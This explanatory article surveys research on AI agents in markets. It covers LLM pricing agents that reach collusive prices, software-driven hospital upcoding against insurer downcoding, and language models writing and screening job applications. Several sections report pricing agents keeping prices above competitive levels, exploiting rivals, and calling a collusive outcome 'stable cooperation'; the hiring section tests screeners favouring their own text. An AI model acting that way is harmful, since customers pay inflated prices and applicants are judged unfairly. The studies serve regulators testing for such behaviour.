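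To test whether concern about price wars affected pricing, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, erased the model's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. Across 3,024 such tests, the next price was 0.039 higher on average. This increase is small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.93, and erasing the notes might itself have affected the price. However, inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices, so the content of the notes does seem to matter.

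Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit warning again led to higher prices, but the effect was weaker. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the warning and 29% with the other instructions. Garra also tried telling the models not to collude, which lowered prices but did not fully solve the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the models' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that set prices at random lowered them further.

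### The history a model sees

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller wins every customer. The cost is 0.10, and each period there are 1,000 customers who will pay up to 0.36. Most programs choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, so the competitive range is 0.10 to 0.126.

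Seven standard learning programs first competed in every possible pairing, for ten million periods each. Some belong to the "no-regret" family, whose strictest members must end up pricing near cost in this market. Most pairs reached the competitive range, including 20 of the 21 that did not involve UCB, a method that chooses the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. Two copies of UCB stayed close to 0.34. Another exception was a pairing that included PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, though most PPO pairings did reach the competitive range. A program can therefore optimise for long-run profit without learning to keep prices high.

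With language models, prices depended on the setup. Bichler and colleagues mainly used Gemini 3 Flash, in two arrangements:

- **Full record.** The model sets one price every period after reading the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices.
- **Summary.** Every 25 or 50 periods, the model reads a summary of how its own prices have performed, without seeing the rival's. It then gives each of the 21 prices a probability, and a program draws prices at random until the next update.

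When two models with the full record competed, they kept prices high and left customers 15% of the available surplus. When both had summaries instead, prices fell to the competitive range and customers kept 95%.

Further tests in the market with differing products help to explain the contrast. Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference if it still had the full record. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the markup above the competitive level, and so did replacing the record with a summary. Doing both reduced it further. Each result comes from only five runs, which varied widely, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

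The full record seems to make a model account for how its rival will respond. In one test, the rival raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step otherwise. From the third period on, the language model matched the rival's price exactly. Because a tie splits the customers, the rival made a sale every time and kept raising its price. By period 21, both were charging the maximum.

Sellers may want to use language models even if the models don't raise prices. Over 2,000 periods, a model with summaries earned 71–72% of the combined profit against four of the standard programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. Customers kept 72–84% of the surplus in these markets. The model's advantage may not last, since most of these programs need far longer than 2,000 periods to settle. Faster learners that use the rival's prices are also harder to exploit, and one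 of them earned 71% of the profit against a model with the full record.

### Anchor-and-harvest

In some markets with differently equipped language models, prices stayed high but never settled at one level. One seller kept its price high, and the other set its price slightly below that and took the customers. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win them back, then raised it again.

In an invented four-period cycle in the market with identical products, the anchor charges 0.36 for three periods and its rival charges 0.347, so the rival earns 247 each time. In the fourth period, the anchor drops its price to 0.334 and earns 234. That is less than a quarter of the total profit, but the anchor would have earned only 52 over the four periods if both sellers had charged 0.126, the top of the competitive range. Customers pay about 0.34 on average, nearly three times the competitive price.

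The sellers' own adjustments keep changing the prices in this cycle, so the prices are not a fixed point. They are not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game either, since the anchor could win every customer at once by dropping to 0.334. The anchor may still profit from not cutting its price if a cut would lower the rival's future prices. The whole pattern is an equilibrium of the repeated game only if neither seller could do better with any other strategy. Bichler and colleagues have not checked this, so they call the pattern a "price regime".

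In one test, a model with the full record competed against one that received a summary every period but could not see its rival's prices. In the last 100 periods, the market price averaged 0.26, and the model with less information undercut the other about three-quarters of the time and took 71% of the profit. When both could see each other's prices, the market price stayed near the maximum, at 0.356, and the model with summaries still took 66% of the profit. It matched the other's price two-thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time. Hiding prices therefore made the market less stable and lowered prices for customers, but the market remained far from competitive.

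These results come from single runs of 300 periods, so they show what can happen but not how often. Three models with the full record kept cycling, while four settled at the maximum price from period 74 onwards. In theory, a fourth seller should make high prices harder to sustain, but one run of each kind is too few to test this.

### When the sellers are different

Real competitors are likely to use different programs and have different data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such differences using DeepSeek-R1 and related programs. They set each model's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

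| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
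| Five patient models | 3% |

In the repeated duopoly, suppose one seller's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4. The impatient seller prefers taking the full monopoly profit of 100 now to receiving half of it every period, which is worth only 50/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 83. The patient seller could prevent this by giving the other 60% of the sales, since 60/(1 − 0.4) = 100, but two programs that communicate only through prices would have to discover that split. Unequal data creates a different problem, because a seller that can't reliably detect undercutting can't reliably punish it.

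A difference in model size slowed convergence but hardly lowered the final price. The smaller model followed the larger one. The figures for three or more sellers need careful interpretation because the benchmarks also change with the number of sellers. In the standard experimental market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, a profit score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A customer score of 1 means customers do as well as at competitive prices, and 0 means they do as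 badly as under a monopoly.

| Four sellers | Runs that settled, out of 20 | Average price | Profit score | Customer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 19 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 19 | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 14 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 0 | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 20 | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 14 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
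| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 16 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 5 | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Whether a market settled was a poor predictor of how customers fared. The all-GPT market never settled, and customers did worse than under a monopoly because prices drifted so high that many people stopped buying. The market with one of each model rarely settled either, but customers did nearly as well as they would have at competitive prices.

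Some markets settled at prices where nobody did well. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00, the price Gemini always opened with. Each earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. If one seller alone had cut its price to 2.00, it would have earned about 0.49 in the next period. These prices were therefore a fixed point of the models' updates but not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In their notes, the models described the outcome as stable cooperation.

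The average profit score was 0.31 across the seven mixed markets and 0.40 when all four sellers used the same model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Which models were mixed seemed to matter more than whether they were mixed. Gemini started with a high price and stopped cutting it after about 30 periods, so markets where it joined Claude or DeepSeek tended to settle at high prices. These effects are uncertain, because no mixed market differed clearly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

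In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent gap gave DeepSeek a profit score of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely responded to undercutting once prices had settled. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that had kept prices high.

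Lee's results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who found that differences between models weaken high prices. Keppo and colleagues varied the models' information and long-run goals, while Lee kept both the same for all four models. Customers may therefore get little protection when sellers merely buy their software from different companies, if every program can watch its rivals and aims for long-run profit.

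### RealPage and shared software

In the laboratory markets, each seller had its own program and could learn about its rivals only from their prices or its own sales. But when competing sellers use the same software, its supplier may collect private information from them and use it to recommend a price to each. Clark and Ershov compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner instead of directly with one another.

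In the two-seller example, a shared program that maximised combined profit could recommend 20 to both sellers on the first day, without having to learn through punishment. Each seller could still earn more by ignoring the advice and charging 19.99, so the program's influence would depend on how closely the sellers followed it. A program that made separate recommendations for each seller could also push prices up by giving each one information about rivals that it would otherwise lack.

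RealPage supplies software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. Renters alleged that competing landlords had used it to coordinate on higher rents, and that it drew on private data from their buildings. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) quotes a RealPage executive who, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents, said, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." This does not establish how much rents would have risen without the software.

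Many of the landlords have agreed to settle the renters' claims. A settlement compensates renters without a trial to determine how the software affected rents.

The US Justice Department brought its own case, which focused on information sharing. Under the settlement it proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software recommends rents, and may train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The comparison is loose, because they varied access to rivals' past prices and did not test a shared program that pools private records.

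States have also begun to regulate shared pricing algorithms. Since January 2026, California has prohibited businesses from using or distributing them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to follow their recommendations. New York passed a law in 2025 against setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends what to charge.

Clark and Ershov explain that competition law in most countries targets agreements or communication between competitors, and that a business does not normally break it just by adopting pricing software. The law may therefore not stop separate programs from reaching high prices on their own. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues' results indicate that such tests should also vary the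 rivals and the history each program receives, because the same language model can set competitive prices in one setup and high prices in another.

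## Hospital billing software and insurers' claims review

In American health care, the price of treatment often depends on paperwork that the hospital completes afterwards. The hospital describes the treatment to the patient's insurer in standard codes, and the insurer decides whether to pay for those codes, pay for cheaper ones or pay nothing. Hospitals and insurers now both use software to win disputes over these codes.

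### From the consultation to the appeal

The loop starts with the medical record. An ambient scribe, a program that listens to the doctor and patient, drafts the clinical note, often with more detail than a busy doctor would type. Coding software then scans the note, laboratory results and older records for diagnoses the hospital could add to the bill.

Extra diagnoses can increase what insurers pay a hospital. For most inpatient stays, the patient's diagnosis-related group determines the payment. Many groups have several tiers, and one secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move a stay into a higher tier. Office visits are also billed by level, up to level 5, and a more detailed note can justify a higher level.

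Insurers use their own software to look for bills that seem too high for the recorded diagnosis, or higher than those of comparable doctors. They may then deny the claim or pay it at a lower level, which is called downcoding. According to Digital Health Insights, Cigna began automatically cutting many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level in October 2025, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. Hospitals can appeal, and software now drafts their appeals too. A similar exchange can happen before treatment, when the insurer requires prior authorisation.

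Each side describes its software as a defence. In a March 2026 Reuters report by Roy and Sneha S K, the finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest listed US hospital chain, called the company's tools a response "to the growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". In the same report, the chief executive of the insurer Centene complained of emergency departments where people with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis".

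The hospital's metric is the payment it collects, less the cost of collecting it. The insurer's is its premium income, less the claims it pays and the cost of reviewing them. Neither metric includes patients' health or the total cost of care. A diagnosis that changes the bill but not the treatment only moves money from the insurer to the hospital. The outcome affects patients and those who pay for insurance, including employers.

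### An escalation game

A game with invented numbers shows how both sides can end up worse off. A hospital and an insurer each decide whether to buy software that costs 3. If only one side buys it, that side gains 10 at the other's expense. If both buy it, the two programs cancel each other out and each side loses the 3 it spent. The table gives the hospital's result first.

| | Insurer does not buy | Insurer buys |
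|---|---|---|
| Hospital does not buy | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| Hospital buys | 7, −10 | −3, −3 |

Buying the software improves the hospital's result from 0 to 7 if the insurer has none, and from −10 to −3 if it does. The hospital therefore buys either way, and so does the insurer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium leaves each side at −3. The equilibrium is stable because a side that dropped its software would fall to −10 and have reason to buy it again. Together they spend 6 without changing how much the insurer pays the hospital. If they recover the money through hospital prices and premiums, premium payers pay more and get no extra care.

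Cheaper software reduces the waste but doesn't end it. Both sides still buy at a price of 1, wasting 2 between them, just as they both buy at a price of 9 and waste 18. They stop buying only when the price exceeds 10, the most that either could win.

Real programs may not fully offset each other. Suppose the insurer's software recovers only 6 of the 10 that the hospital's software gains. After each side pays 3 for its software, the hospital finishes with 4 − 3 = 1 and the insurer with −4 − 3 = −7. The insurer still does better with the software than without it, but its premiums have to cover higher hospital payments as well as the software.

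The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates medical technology, found some support for this account of escalation. Its director also runs a centre that aims for better care at lower cost, so the institute has an interest in savings but no obvious reason to favour either side. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop for leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Several described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages behind each prior-authorisation request. PHTI cites estimates that one round of such a request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30, so an unnecessary extra round wastes $60–80 unless automation makes it cheaper.

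Workshop participants concluded that AI may lower each organisation's costs of handling these requests but has not lowered the cost to the system. This conclusion rests on anonymous testimony rather than measurement, but it carries some weight because the testimony came from both industries. Axios reports that insurers and providers in the group also agreed that coding had become more intensive.

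Automated appeals could do some good. PHTI notes that in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older people, only 12% of prior-authorisation denials are appealed, but 82% of those appeals succeed. So about 10 of every 100 denials are reversed and 88 go unchallenged. Many of the 88 may have weaker grounds for appeal, but if appeals cost almost nothing, insurers would gain less from denials they can't defend.

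### The Blue Cross figures

The most detailed public estimates of rising bills come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. Its members pay these bills, so it has an interest in blaming hospitals for higher costs.

In their March 2026 brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025, using only diagnosis groups with more than one tier. They compared the cost of the 2024–25 stays with what those stays would have cost if the share of stays in higher tiers had remained at its 2022–23 level.

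Suppose a simple stay pays $10,000 and a complex one $14,000. If the complex share of 100 stays rises from 50% to 60%, the total bill rises from $1.2 million to $1.24 million, and the method attributes the extra $40,000 to coding. This calculation alone can't show whether patients were sicker or their records were more thorough.

Across insurers with about 62 million members, inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute roughly a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without more care. The share of cases coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

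Choosing hospitals by their growth guarantees a contrast with the others, though Wennberg and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that something unusual was happening in the fast-growing hospitals. These hospitals also started below the others, and about two-thirds of their increase only brought them up to the level where the others finished.

To check whether patients were sicker, the researchers looked at anaemia after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion.

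| Share of maternity admissions | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The brief describes transfusion rates as relatively flat, but the rate in the fast-growing hospitals rose by half. Anaemia codes tripled in those hospitals, so transfusions fell from about 20 to 10 for every 100 anaemia codes. That ratio hardly changed at the other hospitals.

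One insurer also audited patients' charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth. The share of its maternity admissions coded with this anaemia rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of inflated coding in the brief, but it comes from an insurer's own audit of one extreme hospital system.

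In its announcement, the association put the possible national cost at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The brief analyses only inpatient claims, so the outpatient figure is harder to assess.

Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports on a second analysis, from September, which found that more complex inpatient billing cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and those of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The association said that anaemia diagnoses also increased but transfusions did not. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost was less than $5 per person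 per year.

The association's case against AI is weaker than its case that coding has changed. In the March brief, the link to AI rests mainly on timing, hospital surveys and vendors' announcements. Coding was also intensifying before generative AI arrived, and Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite studies that found the same trend in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that in September the association noted that some of the new diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values". Such diagnoses are easy for software to find, so it is plausible that AI contributed, but this doesn't measure how much.

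### Sicker patients or better records

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues instead that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is spreading and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It adds that AI makes coding more accurate, that hospitals audit their own codes, and that official coding rules have changed. The association represents the hospitals that receive the payments, so its interest is opposite to Blue Cross's.

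Its main figure is a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' own codes determine the index, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing is also a poor explanation for why anaemia codes in maternity wards tripled within three years, especially when other hospitals saw almost no change.

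The objection to the transfusion test is stronger. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents hospital finance staff, points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often manage this anaemia with iron, medication or observation instead of transfusion. If hospitals used to record only the severe cases, better records would mostly add mild ones, and transfusions would stay roughly constant.

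HFMA also describes a study by Trilliant Health, a firm that advises both providers and insurers, of six health systems that had publicly announced using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, office visits at all six shifted towards higher billing levels, by different amounts. Trilliant thought fraud unlikely and suggested that doctors had previously coded visits too low, partly for fear of breaking the law against false claims. The study at least starts from known users of AI, but the rules for coding visits changed during the same years, so scribes can't explain the whole shift.

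*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs, who accepted that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought inflated coding more likely.

Claims data alone can't settle the dispute. Under the official definition, which RACmonitor sets out, a secondary condition counts if it affects the patient's care, for instance by requiring clinical evaluation or treatment. A diagnosis can therefore be legitimate without a transfusion, but a slightly abnormal blood test that nobody acted on probably doesn't qualify.

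A better test would have independent clinicians review charts from before and after a hospital adopted the software, without knowing which period each chart came from or what the hospital had billed. They would need to count both the recorded diagnoses that don't meet the definition and the valid ones the hospital missed. For example, a hospital's anaemia codes might rise from 40 to 123 per 1,000 births. The bills would be the same whether 120 patients in each period met the definition or only 50. In the first case, the hospital used to miss about 80 patients and now codes almost correctly. In the second, at least 73 of the 123 later codes are invalid. Reviewing similar hospitals without the software would help show how much of the change the software caused.

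The US Government Accountability Office, which has no stake in the payments, concludes that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their overall effect on spending is uncertain. The first nationwide study of how ambient scribes affect spending, by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, is scheduled to finish in December 2026.

### Denials that everyone can predict

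Insurers were denying large numbers of claims well before the current software arrived. In *Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions*, League, Shepard and Wagner (2026) ask why denials persist when a provider gains nothing from a claim it knows will fail. They used a Massachusetts database of claims from about 60 commercial insurers and several public programmes, covering services from 2013 to 2020 and counting each item on a bill separately.

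Insurers denied 14% of items overall and 26% in Medicare Advantage. They denied the cheapest services at about five times the rate of the most expensive ones, and patients with higher spending had no larger share of their items denied, so efforts to block expensive care don't explain this pattern well on their own. In 28% of denials, the service was one that the insurer turned down more than 80% of the time.

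League and colleagues first model one insurer and one provider. Each patient needs either an expensive or a cheap treatment, and the provider makes a larger profit on the expensive one. The insurer can pay for an audit, and it refuses payment if the treatment doesn't match the patient's need. As with the tax inspector and the filer, the equilibrium with denials is mixed. The insurer audits a share of expensive claims equal to

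(m_H − m_L)/p_H,

where m_H and m_L are the profits on the expensive and cheap treatments and p_H is the price of the expensive one. At that rate, the provider gains nothing on average by overtreating. The provider overtreats just often enough that a share c/p_H of expensive claims is improper, where c is the cost of an audit, so the insurer is indifferent about auditing.

Suppose an expensive treatment costs the insurer 200 and earns the provider 80, a cheap one earns the provider 40, and an audit costs 20. The insurer then audits (80 − 40)/200 = 20% of expensive claims, and 20/200 = 10% of them are improper, so it denies 2% of expensive claims. It never denies a cheap claim, and the provider never bills for a service the insurer doesn't cover. The data contradict all three predictions.

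The model fits much better when there are several insurers with different rules and tailoring each bill is costly for the provider. Suppose a clinic measures every patient's blood oxygen. Half its patients have an insurer that pays 10 for the test, and the other half have one that never pays for it separately. Filing a claim costs 1, and checking a patient's insurance rules costs 2. Billing for everyone earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 per patient. Checking first and filing only the claims that will succeed earns 0.5 × (10 − 1) − 2 = 2.5. The clinic therefore earns more by billing for everyone, even though half its claims are certain to fail.

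Differences between insurers' documentation rules have a similar effect. A provider that writes all its notes in one style compromises between the insurers' requirements, favouring the insurer that covers most of its patients. Every insurer then finds fault with some of the notes, even for cheap and appropriate care. League and colleagues call this a coordination failure. No insurer can fix it alone, because each provider deals with a different mix of insurers. In their model, an insurer also has little reason to adapt to providers' notes, since every denial saves it a payment.

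Several findings support this explanation:

- For some routine services, including the blood-oxygen test, certain insurers denied almost every claim while others rarely did. Services with such a sharp split made up 22% of items but 43% of denials.
- Denial rates rose by about 5 percentage points, or 35%, when patients changed insurers, mostly because providers billed the old one.
- Providers that billed an insurer more often generally had fewer denials from it.
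- In two of the three health systems that owned an insurer, that insurer denied fewer of the system's claims than expected, by 5.1 and 1.9 percentage points. In the third, it denied 2.2 points more.

The study doesn't include the effects of generative AI, but its logic suggests that software could help. If software cut the cost of checking rules in the clinic example from 2 to 0.4, checking first would earn 4.1 and the clinic would stop filing hopeless claims. The same investment could therefore reduce denials caused by confusion while intensifying disputes over how sick a patient was.

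### What reaches patients

League and colleagues report that patients appear to bear relatively little of the direct cost of denied claims. Providers usually absorb the loss or try again, although patients may receive confusing notices and sometimes an unexpected bill.

Higher coding can also raise patients' costs more directly. A patient who pays 20% of the cost of a visit pays $10 more if a higher code raises the price from $130 to $180. PHTI illustrates this effect and a slower one through premiums, but measures neither. It also notes that disputes over prior authorisation delay care. The Blue Cross analyses measured bills and treatments, but not how well patients recovered. The evidence of harm is therefore mainly financial, and it is unknown how much of the extra cost patients have paid.

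When an insurer cuts payments across the board, it also takes money from hospitals that never used AI to raise their bills. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that these hospitals are disproportionately small, rural and independent. They correspond to the hospital that finishes with −10 in the escalation game.

### UnitedHealth on both sides

Becker's reports in *UnitedHealthcare CEO* that Tim Noel, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, accepts that AI is raising costs but expects the effect to fade. "I don't think that that's going to be persistent," he said in June 2026, predicting that it "will get to saturation". His prediction has some logic, because a patient has only so many conditions to record. But saturation would stop the increase without reversing it. In the example of 100 stays, the insurer would still pay an extra $40,000 every year after the complex share levelled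 off at 60%.

Other forecasts suggest that costs will rise further first. Becker's reports that PwC, a consultancy, expects employers' medical costs to grow faster in 2027 than in any of the previous 17 years, and names AI coding as one of five main causes. Nearly 70% of the insurers PwC surveyed ranked AI coding among their top three concerns. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who heads the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, also expects AI to raise costs at first but thinks long-term savings will justify the increase.

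UnitedHealthcare's sister company, Optum, sells hospitals an AI-assisted coding and billing platform called Integrity One. More than 100 health systems use it, and Becker's calls it the company's best-selling AI product. If the insurer's parent in the escalation game also sold the hospital its software, the parent would lose 3 as an insurer and earn 3 as a vendor, ignoring production costs, while the hospital would still lose 3. The parent would then have less reason than other insurers to want the contest to end. This doesn't show that the sales influenced Noel's forecast.

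### Shared rules and different payment

League and colleagues recommend standard billing rules and more consistent coverage across insurers. Insurers' requirements currently differ widely. PHTI cites a study of more than 5,000 procedure codes for which at least one of four major insurers required prior authorisation. All four required it for only 3% of those codes. A federal rule requires many government-funded and marketplace plans to give providers electronic access to their requirements and decisions by January 2027. That should make the rules easier to check, but each insurer can still decide for itself which care is medically necessary.

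Restricting only one side could leave premium payers worse off. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to limit AI-enabled downcoding by insurers. In the escalation game, if such a law stopped the insurer from using its software, the two sides' combined waste would fall from 6 to 3, but the insurer would lose 10 to the hospital. If only the hospital were restricted, it would lose 10 to the insurer. Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested audits to catch sudden increases in billing and a requirement that hospitals disclose when AI helps choose a code.

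They also generally supported changing prices, because even accurate coding raises total spending if the price of each code stays the same. In the earlier example, cutting both prices by about 3.2% would bring the bill for 100 stays back from $1.24 million to $1.2 million. But the bill at a hospital that still coded 50% of its stays as complex would fall to about $1.16 million, giving that hospital a stronger reason to buy the software. PHTI's short-term proposal avoids some of this problem by lowering prices for high-level office visits only at practices whose coding has suddenly intensified.

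A larger reform would reduce what each side can gain by buying the software. If being the only buyer gained a side 2 instead of 10, neither side would pay 3 for it. Insurers could achieve this by narrowing the gap between what they pay for simple and complex stays, at the risk of underpaying hospitals that treat sicker patients. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) blames the wider system of paying a fee for each service, which rewards more visits and procedures.

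Paying for a patient's care as a whole would remove that incentive, but the payment would still have to reflect how sick the patient is. Medicare Advantage already pays insurers more for sicker members. The American Hospital Association cites a federal advisory commission's 2025 estimate that insurers' own upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

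## Job applications written and screened by language models

Language models now write and screen many job applications, much as rival programs write and check hospital bills. Applicants want a good chance of a job for little effort, and employers want able workers without spending long choosing them. Applicants are affected most, because a screening program can reject them for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

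### Why a letter can reveal ability

Employers often can't observe ability directly. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding action can reveal it, even if the action has no use in itself, as long as it is less demanding for able people than for others. Economists call such an action a signal.

Suppose ten people, five of them able, apply for five jobs, each worth 2 to whoever gets it. Writing a tailored letter takes effort equivalent to 1 for an able applicant and 3 for the others, because they struggle to understand what the job involves. If employers hire only people who send tailored letters, an able applicant gains 2 − 1 = 1 by writing one, while anyone else would lose 1. Only able applicants write tailored letters, so employers are right to trust the letters, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change what they do.

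If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, all ten applicants write letters. Employers can't judge ability from the letters, so they can do no better than choose at random. But an applicant still can't safely skip the letter if employers reject applications without one.

| | Only the able write | Everyone writes |
|---|---|---|
| Able workers hired, on average | 5 | 2.5 |
| Able applicant's expected gain | 1 | 0.9 |
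| Other applicant's expected gain | 0 | 0.9 |
| All ten applicants' gain | 5 | 9 |

Applicants as a group do better because they spend 1 on letters instead of 5, but able applicants do worse. Employers also do worse, and their loss outweighs the applicants' overall gain if an able worker is worth at least 1.6 more to them than another worker.

A signal can also remain informative but become more expensive. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each page to 0.2 for able applicants and 0.25 for others. Employers could still identify able applicants by expecting slightly more than eight pages, which would cost the others more than the job is worth. The letter would then cost able applicants about 1.6, compared with 1 for the original letter. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this can happen when an AI company chooses its technology and prices to maximise profit. The company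 can also profit from giving weaker applicants more help, because stronger applicants then have to buy more help to distinguish themselves.

### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of collapse on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

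To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the job. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no credit for tailoring. The researchers used the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application as a proxy for effort. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

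They then estimated how a proposal's score, the price and other visible facts affected an employer's choice. Dividing the effect of a better score by the effect of a lower price gives the value of tailoring in dollars. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

| Observed on the platform | Before ChatGPT | After |
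|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as better tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The scores and dollar values in the last column come from jobs posted after March 2024. By then, tailoring no longer predicted whether the chosen worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Employers still responded to tailoring, but its value was a little over half what it had been.

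The study's best-known figure, that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used workers' prices and effort from before ChatGPT to infer each worker's ability and cost of doing the job. They then simulated the same market without proposals, leaving employers only prices and visible facts such as reputation and country. Employers in the simulation also hired the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, while employers were hardly affected because lower wages made up for less able workers.

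Able applicants lose so much partly because they tend to have higher costs, which makes it hard for them to compete on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics don't help them much either, because these explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

The simulation isolates one effect of AI by assuming that proposals become worthless and nothing else changes. In the real market, tailoring kept some of its value, and AI may also have made coders more productive. The actual job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. This doesn't refute the simulation, because AI could have helped less able workers finish jobs they would once have failed. But it shows that the 19% figure does not measure what happened.

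Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same platform responded after it launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between a letter and the job description. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52%. The correlation between the worker's reputation score and that decision rose by 22%, which suggests that employers turned to evidence that AI couldn't easily produce.

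Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch. The simulated 5% fall in wages hadn't appeared by then, although a longer study might find it. Their totals also can't show whether employers were hiring less able people. The move towards reputation could favour established workers over newcomers, who have no track record.

### Screening programs and their own prose

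An employer with 63 applications to read has a good reason to let a program read them first. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether such a program favours text it wrote itself. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common and removed the opening summary from each. Several models then wrote new summaries from the rest of the résumé. Each model also acted as the evaluator, choosing between its own summary and the original without being told which was which.

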